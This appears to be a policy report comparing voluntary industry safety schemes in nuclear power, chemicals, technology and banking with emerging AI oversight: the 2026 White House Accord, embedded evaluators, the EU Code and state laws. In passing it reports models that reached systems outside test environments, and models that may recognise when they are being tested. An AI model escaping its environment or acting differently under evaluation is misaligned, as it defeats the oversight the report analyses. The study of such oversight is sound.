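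People in the nuclear industry tend to credit INPO as one of several causes of its improvement. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, attributes two decades of improvement to the utilities' own culture, a strong independent regulator, the regulator's focus on the largest risks, and INPO. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, give three reasons why INPO had an easier task than Responsible Care. It dealt with fewer companies, regulation limited economic competition between them, and the public regulator was the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling, which Claims Journal (2010) reported would have operated alongside strong federal regulation.

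Nuclear companies feared an accident at any plant for financial as well as political reasons. Devanney, a blogger who rates INPO far above the public regulator, argues that American liability law made them "the effective insurers of each other", because they would all have to help pay for a disaster at one plant. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This is one man's opinion, but it would explain why competitors were willing to send their best operators to each other's plants.

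Safe operation is also profitable in this industry. An INPO executive told Camacho that a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a company that avoids shutdowns by running its reactor carefully sells more electricity. It is less clear whether limited competition was essential. INPO says the industry reaffirmed its mission through decades of change, including deregulation, and every utility with a nuclear plant still belongs. An association formed under favourable conditions may survive after some of them have gone.

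Companies outside the established industry may provide a better test. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, and an adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Many of these companies are start-ups with Silicon Valley backers, and they have yet to see any benefit from INPO in their own operations. Meanwhile, the regulator plans to reduce its inspections, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture so robust. If plants remain as safe with fewer official inspections and some operators outside INPO, the shared fear and the regulator will look less important than Rees thought. If standards slip, it will be hard to tell which of the two changes was responsible.

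### Outside assessors at technology companies

The Global Network Initiative is a closer parallel to AI, because some AI companies belong to it. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics, and Meta joined later. Members promise to protect their users' privacy and freedom of expression when a government demands personal data or asks them to remove content. The initiative has its own staff. Its board includes people from outside the industry as well as company representatives, which is an advantage over INPO and the Frontier Model Forum.

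Every few years, an independent assessor examines a company's policies and a selection of the cases it has handled, and reports to the board. The board then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to apply the principles and is improving over time. Because this standard is based on effort, a company that often gives way to governments could still meet it if it had a serious process for considering each demand.

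Critics mainly object to how little the assessments reveal. The public sees a summary and the board's verdict, but not the assessor's full report. The assessor may not see everything either, because a company can withhold legally privileged documents, and secrecy laws may forbid it to discuss some government demands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned in 2013 after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. It no longer believed company representatives were free to tell it what governments were making them do.

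The board can end a company's membership, but no insurer or regulator backs its verdict as they do INPO's. There is also no public register of how companies answer secret demands, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry for this scheme. The assessments may well have led companies to write better procedures and to refuse some demands they would once have accepted, but outsiders largely cannot check this.

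An AI pledge with outside assessors would face the same security problem, and a developer might also refuse to show an assessor its most valuable research. INPO deals with this by letting a few powerful outsiders see information that the public cannot. The initiative's assessors and board have some of that access, but much less power than INPO's outsiders to act on what they see.

### A secretariat that could not keep its members

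Organisation was not enough to make the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's pledge last. The alliance began in 2021, and the United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative hosted its secretariat. Member banks promised to cut the emissions linked to their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. They had 18 months to set their first interim targets, which were to concentrate on the most polluting sectors. They also had to report on their progress every year, and it was somebody's job to read those reports.

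The six largest American banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025. Donald Trump was about to return to the presidency, and Republican politicians had been attacking climate alliances for years, partly as possible breaches of competition law. Large banks in Canada, Japan and Europe followed. In April 2025, the members still in the alliance voted to loosen its rules on how ambitious targets had to be, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. In October, the remaining members voted to end the alliance as a membership body, and it ceased operating.

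The secretariat had no answer because the alliance relied on banks wanting to belong. In 2021, membership pleased customers, investors and governments. By the end of 2024, it exposed American banks to lawsuits and hostile officials, and leaving had few consequences. In terms of the compliance inequality, the benefit of keeping the promise had fallen, its cost had risen, and the alliance had no sanction strong enough to compensate. Its most severe penalty was removal from the list of members, which could not deter a bank that was already leaving.

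The collapse is better evidence about membership than about lending, because several of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets, and a bank could also have stayed in the alliance while lending as before. It shows that staff, targets and regular reports are not always enough to hold a coalition together. They may still have been useful while the banks wanted to be members, and a pledge without a secretariat might not have lasted any longer.

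Its end also shows a danger of relying on the largest members to provide a common good, which Olson thought they might do. If those members decide that the good is no longer worth it, the smaller ones cannot replace them, and each departure makes it harder for the remaining members to justify staying.

### The four cases side by side

| | Secretariat | Monitoring | Sanction | Outside regulator | Result |
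|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Trade association staff | Self-assessment; outside certification from 2005 | Expulsion possible, but not used by 2000 | Yes, but not tied to the programme | No benefit found for pollution; fewer accidents in one study; no clear gain from certification |
| INPO | Yes | On-site inspections with grades | Peer pressure, insurance rates, suspension | Yes, with power to shut plants | Good safety record, but INPO's share of the credit is unknown |
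| Global Network Initiative | Yes | Periodic outside assessment | Loss of membership | None behind its verdicts | Hard to judge from public evidence |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Yes, hosted by a UN body | Annual reporting against targets | Removal from the alliance | None behind its targets | Large members left; ceased operating in 2025 |

These four cases were picked for their differences, so they cannot show how often self-regulation works, but they can help rule out some claims about what makes it work. All four schemes had a secretariat, so that cannot explain the difference between INPO and the others. Responsible Care and the banking alliance show that having an organisation is not enough. The cases cannot show that a public regulator is necessary, because INPO had a strong regulator but also had intrusive inspections, an insurer that read its reports, a small membership, shared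 liability and a product that sells better when it is safe. Any one of these, or several together, could have made the difference.

The cleanest comparison in the table is within Responsible Care, because the industry stayed the same while the monitoring changed. It suggests that what monitors check matters. An auditor who confirms that a company has a procedure may have little effect on what the company releases into a river, and an AI auditor who confirms only that a developer has a safety framework could have similarly little effect on what the developer does.

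Like the chemical companies, AI developers compete hard but share a reputation, so a careless developer can harm a careful one. But chemical companies had to publish their emissions, and King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable register of what each developer's models have done, which makes it easier for a developer to hide behind a pledge.

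The leading AI developers are about as few in number as INPO's members, and the Hugging Face incident prompted changes at more than one company, as Three Mile Island did. In most other respects, AI developers differ from nuclear utilities. A utility loses nothing if operators in the next state learn to run their plant more safely, whereas an AI developer may give away an advantage when it shares what it knows. No liability scheme makes Anthropic pay for an accident at xAI. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear power with finance, likewise warn that one industry cannot simply adopt every mechanism that works in another.

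Like the members of the Global Network Initiative, AI developers have secrets that they have good reason to keep from the public, and a few of them are members themselves. Like the banks, they are free to leave a voluntary scheme. If an American government turned against joint safety standards, or officials treated them as a breach of competition law, belonging to an AI coalition could very quickly become riskier.

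OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are reportedly planning a standards body without government oversight. It could fairly easily copy INPO's inspections, grades and closed meeting of chief executives, and it could persuade insurers to ask for its reports. It would find it much harder to reproduce plant operators' fear of a regulator that can shut them down. It would also have to win over newcomers that, like the reactor start-ups, have not had an accident that would make them want to join.

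## Whether outside auditors and legal duties can do the work of a shared organisation

While OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan their standards body, auditors and legislators have begun to do some of the work it might do. All three companies have promised to use outside auditors, and California, Illinois and the European Union now legally require safety work that used to be voluntary. A pledge could work without a secretariat if auditors and regulators together ruled on what vague promises mean, provided money, monitored and compared the companies, and imposed sanctions.

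### The Accord's four layers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 relies heavily on auditors. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both the earlier White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, did not sign it.

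The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also makes sure that they do not hack into technical systems.
2. An internal team. Its staff check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
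3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the staff running the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The controls must cover "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so each company can decide what else to include. "Auditor or evaluator" could mean an accountancy firm that inspects procedures or a laboratory that attacks the model to see what it does. The text names no common auditor or method and leaves standards to the companies' regular meetings. It does not require publication of the auditors' findings, and it sets no penalty.

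Defenders of the Accord think the government will get more from the companies by working with them. The vice president praised this approach at the launch, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant step that the leaders of every major American developer had committed to several layers of audits and reviews. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, saying the United States must stay ahead of China, and Business Standard describes the Accord as an attempt to strengthen safeguards without slowing development. The signatories also agreed that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law as the technology evolves.

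The main weakness in this case is that much of what the companies promised was already in place when things went wrong. Many AI developers had internal safety teams before they signed, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Yet three of the six signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment. If internal controls and checkers failed to prevent those incidents, any improvement will have to come from the outside auditor and the board committee, both of which each company chooses for itself.

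### From September to December 2026

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Crowell & Moring also lists a senior technology official at the Department of War and the head of the federal personnel office as leaders. The Force must coordinate federal policy and, within 120 days, report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

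The White House's AI task force is the nearest thing the Accord has to an office, but it is temporary and has another job. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. That started the 120 days it has to report, so its report is due in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a study from the president's scientific advisers on three subjects, including "model control and accountability". All four of its leaders also run other organisations or departments. The climate alliance had the same arrangement, relying on part of the staff of a United Nations agency, and achieved little.

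The Force and the six signatories met on 3 December and agreed on the Accord's first dates. By then, news reports listed SpaceX, which owns xAI, as a signatory instead of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the White House's account of the meeting. The table lists the dates and what they do not settle.

| What the companies agreed to do | Date | What remains open |
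|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must complete an audit |
| Announce a process for internal controls over "critical areas" | 31 December 2026 | Which areas are critical |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Whether all six will share them, and when the controls must be fully in place |
| Have a board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | Whether anyone outside the company will see the result |

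Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The meeting does make part of the Accord easy to check, namely whether each company has an auditor by New Year's Day. But IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the same meeting, points out that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas", so the companies are due to announce how they will monitor these areas without a settled definition of them.

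*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the Force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. No other report confirms this, and the outlet is minor. If Faisal is right, this is the first time the Forum's staff have been used for a collective pledge, though only to pass on messages. Nvidia and xAI were not among the Forum's six members at the end of 2024, so the Forum might also have to deal with companies that do not fund it.

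### What an audit leaves undecided

An auditor checks one company against that company's own controls. Suppose one signatory plans to review every alarm from its monitoring system within an hour, another plans to review a tenth of its alarms within a week, and both do so. An auditor who asks whether the controls are operating as intended should give both companies a clean report, and readers could not tell from the reports which company was more careful.

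A secretariat would first decide what counts as adequate monitoring under the same promise, perhaps that a person must look at every serious alarm within a day. Its staff would then send all six auditors the same questions and compare the answers. Everyone would be able to see that the second company had failed to meet the standard, and why.

Auditors of company accounts don't need such instructions from their clients' competitors because boards with permanent staff already write accounting standards and keep them up to date. An investor can compare the profits of two firms because both had to calculate profit in the same way. AI safety has few standards of that kind. In the chemical industry, certificates confirmed that a company had a management system, but they had no measurable effect on pollution. This suggests that audits may achieve little without such standards.

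The signatories could write the standards at their regular meetings. Crowell & Moring says this carries a legal risk, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A standard for auditors is easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, but the companies' lawyers may still prefer one so general that it places no burden on any company.

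### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, shortly before the Accord, Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. Both go further than the Accord's promise of an external assessment, which an auditor could carry out from documents alone.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, explains why access matters in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using it internally for months, a period when some of the most serious loss-of-control risks could arise. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it, and testing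 the model alone cannot reveal these. Apollo adds that a model may realise it is being tested. It also argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument about timing is still sound.

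Anthropic was the first to act. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which it published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this kind of access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The terms described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) seem fairly generous. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built.

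An evaluator's freedom to publish matters as much as its access. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, but METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the removal was justified. Assessors for the Global Network Initiative don't have this freedom, since the public sees only a summary of their work. METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers for evaluators, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest, needs the company's approval to publish its findings.

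Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that big banks have whole teams of examiners and that METR's staff would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic and hoped the practice would become standard.

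Anthropic could address Krell's objection about numbers by inviting more people, but that would not fix another weakness in the comparison with banks. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can publish a critical report, but the report's influence depends on how customers, officials and Anthropic's own staff respond. Anthropic also chose METR, and no law requires it to continue the arrangement after a report it dislikes.

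OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of embedded assessments by Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four evaluators credible and welcomes the work, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's pledge. He takes this omission as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from the pledge, and hopes that the first phase will lead to something stronger.

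His complaint illustrates why a secretariat would be useful. Two companies made what sounded like the same promise within days of each other, then carried it out differently. No one had written down what "employee-level access" includes, so a blogger had to say that one version was weaker.

Because METR has worked inside both companies, it may eventually be able to compare their practices in a way that readers of their published frameworks cannot. But a fair comparison would require similar access at each company, and both sets of terms would have to let METR publish its findings.

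### The EU's public supervisor

The EU Code of Practice is voluntary but has a regulator behind it. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most powerful models. The EU AI Act presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train is one of these.

A signatory of that chapter must write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. Before it releases a covered model in the EU, it must also send a report explaining the risks it found, what it did about them and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. For the main kinds of severe risk, it must define measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched for a qualified evaluator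 and found none.

The AI Office can therefore do several things that the Seoul pledge left to the signatories. It can decide that a threshold is too vague, because it has to judge whether the signatory's approach satisfies the Act. It can compare companies, because it receives all their reports. Under the Act, the Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

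The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for departing from its own framework only if doing so also breaches the Act.

The public benefits less from this than the regulator does. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office may know that one developer's safeguards are much weaker than another's without customers or researchers knowing it.

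### California and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law turned the main promise of the Seoul pledge into a legal duty by requiring large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

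The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outsiders to assess risk, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review theframework at least once a year. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This record is a real gain for anyone monitoring the companies. Stelling and colleagues had complained that without one, outsiders could not tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

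The law provides for only limited monitoring, with no routine inspections. Developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers. From 2027, the office's annual report on incidents must be anonymous, so readers will not be able to use it to compare companies.

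Only the state's attorney general can seek a fine, which can be up to $1 million per violation. A developer can be fined for ignoring its own framework, failing to publish a required document or making a false statement about its compliance. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

Under the compliance inequality, a developer's incentive to comply depends heavily on the size of the fine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has $10 billion in annual revenue. Its framework requires it to delay a release, which would cost it $20 million, and it gains nothing from complying except avoiding the fine. A $1 million fine would not be enough to make it comply, even if it were certain to be caught. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million, so a chance of detection above one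 in 15 would be enough. In practice, courts and regulators rarely impose the maximum, but one decision may involve several violations, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity, which a company might fear more than the fine.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. This removes a weakness of the Accord, whose signatories can dismiss an auditor without breaking any law. Annual audits will also show whether a company has fixed the faults found the year before. But developers release new models every few months, and the first compulsory audit is more than a year away. Whether the results can be used to compare companies will depend on what the auditors measure. If each auditor checks only whether a company follows its own procedures, the example of the two alarm systems still applies.

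California has begun to address who is fit to do such audits. Crowell & Moring report that Californian laws signed in autumn 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors. A common test for auditors should make it harder for a company to hire a friendly firm with no relevant expertise, though it falls short of a common standard for developers.

The state laws also have opponents in Washington. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy and refer them to a Justice Department litigation team. According to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), that review was overdue in April 2026. Officials also had orders to consider withholding broadband money from some states and creating a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. Congress could instead move in the same direction as the states. Crowell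 & Moring describe a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would include internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation.

Existing federal law may give even the Accord some force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and for many years it has brought cases against firms that broke their published privacy promises. A signatory that told its customers it had an independent auditor when it had none might face a similar case. The FTC's chairman is one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, so he knows what the companies promised. But a vague promise is hard to enforce this way too, because the agency would have to show that the company had misled someone.

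### The reward for vagueness

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that writes that it will stop training when a model passes a particular test can be fined for carrying on, but not if it writes only that it "may consider" stopping. A cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording, and the most conscientious developer would carry the greatest legal risk. SB 53 is open to this objection because it requires developers to describe how they approach thresholds but does not set any.

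The revisions since then give the objection limited support. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. None of the three reasons it gave concerned legal liability, although a company would be unlikely to publicise that reason. More importantly, the promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary because Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. Its removal is therefore weak evidence that companies are loosening commitments they can be fined for breaking.

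The timing of other changes also suggests that the law was not the main cause. xAI dropped its specific capability thresholds in August 2025, and Google DeepMind replaced a numerical threshold with looser wording that September, both before the governor signed SB 53. The companies may have been preparing for the bill, which was already before the legislature, but competition explains these changes at least as well.

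Anthropic's two documents suggest that the law could encourage companies to be cautious about what they legally commit to. A company can put what it is sure of achieving in the document that the state enforces, and its more ambitious aims in one that the state does not. That is better than having no enforceable document, but a scorer who reads only the voluntary policy may give the company credit for promises it deliberately left out of the document the attorney general can enforce.

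Lawmakers can limit the incentive by setting a minimum for what a framework must contain. The EU Code does this by requiring measurable risk levels, and the AI Office can object if a company's levels are meaningless. To do this, a regulator has to employ people who understand the models. California's annual reviews should provide better evidence on the Californian law, because they will produce successive versions of each enforceable framework, with reasons for any significant change. If several frameworks change "will" to "may" while the companies' voluntary policies stay firm, the fines are the most likely explanation.

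### Auditor, regulator and secretariat

The table compares the arrangements on the five things a secretariat might supply. The last row describes an arrangement with staff and a budget but no powers granted by the state. "Not assessed" means the same as before.

| Arrangement | Interpretation | Money | Monitoring | Comparison | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The signatories, at their meetings | No common fund found | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee at each company | None found | None in the text |
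| Embedded evaluators | Each company and evaluator | Not assessed | Close, but by small teams | Possible where one evaluator works at several companies | Bad publicity |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | Public funds | Reports to the AI Office, which can investigate | Possible for the AI Office, much less so for the public | Fines under the AI Act, and orders to restrict a model |
| SB 53 | Attorney general and courts, after a suspected breach | Public funds | Incident reports, risk summaries and whistleblowers | Anyone can compare the published frameworks | Up to $1 million per violation |
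| SB 315 | Not assessed | Not assessed | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Depends on the auditors' methods | Not assessed |
| Secretariat | Its staff, before any breach | Dedicated budget | Whatever access the signatories allow | Its staff, using one template | Whatever the signatories allow, such as publicity or expulsion |

A regulator can clearly impose stronger sanctions than a shared organisation. No association of AI developers is likely to let its own staff fine a member 3% of its turnover, and a company cannot resign from a law as the large banks resigned from their climate alliance. Embedded evaluators would know much more about a company than a secretariat that depended on documents from its signatories, because they can see how the company behaves between its official reports.

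The American arrangements are weakest on interpretation. Under SB 53, a developer may learn what its own framework means only when the attorney general sues, and under the Accord it may never learn. A secretariat could answer questions of interpretation in advance for everyone. The AI Office can do this too, but its answers apply to models on the European market, and a developer may behave differently elsewhere.

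The laws also leave out some of the Seoul signatories. SB 53 does not require a framework from a developer whose revenue is below $500 million or whose models were trained with less computing power than the law's threshold, however dangerous its models might be. A collective pledge can cover these companies, as well as those with no business in California or Europe. If they joined a pledge with a secretariat, its staff could at least ask them the questions that regulators ask their larger rivals.
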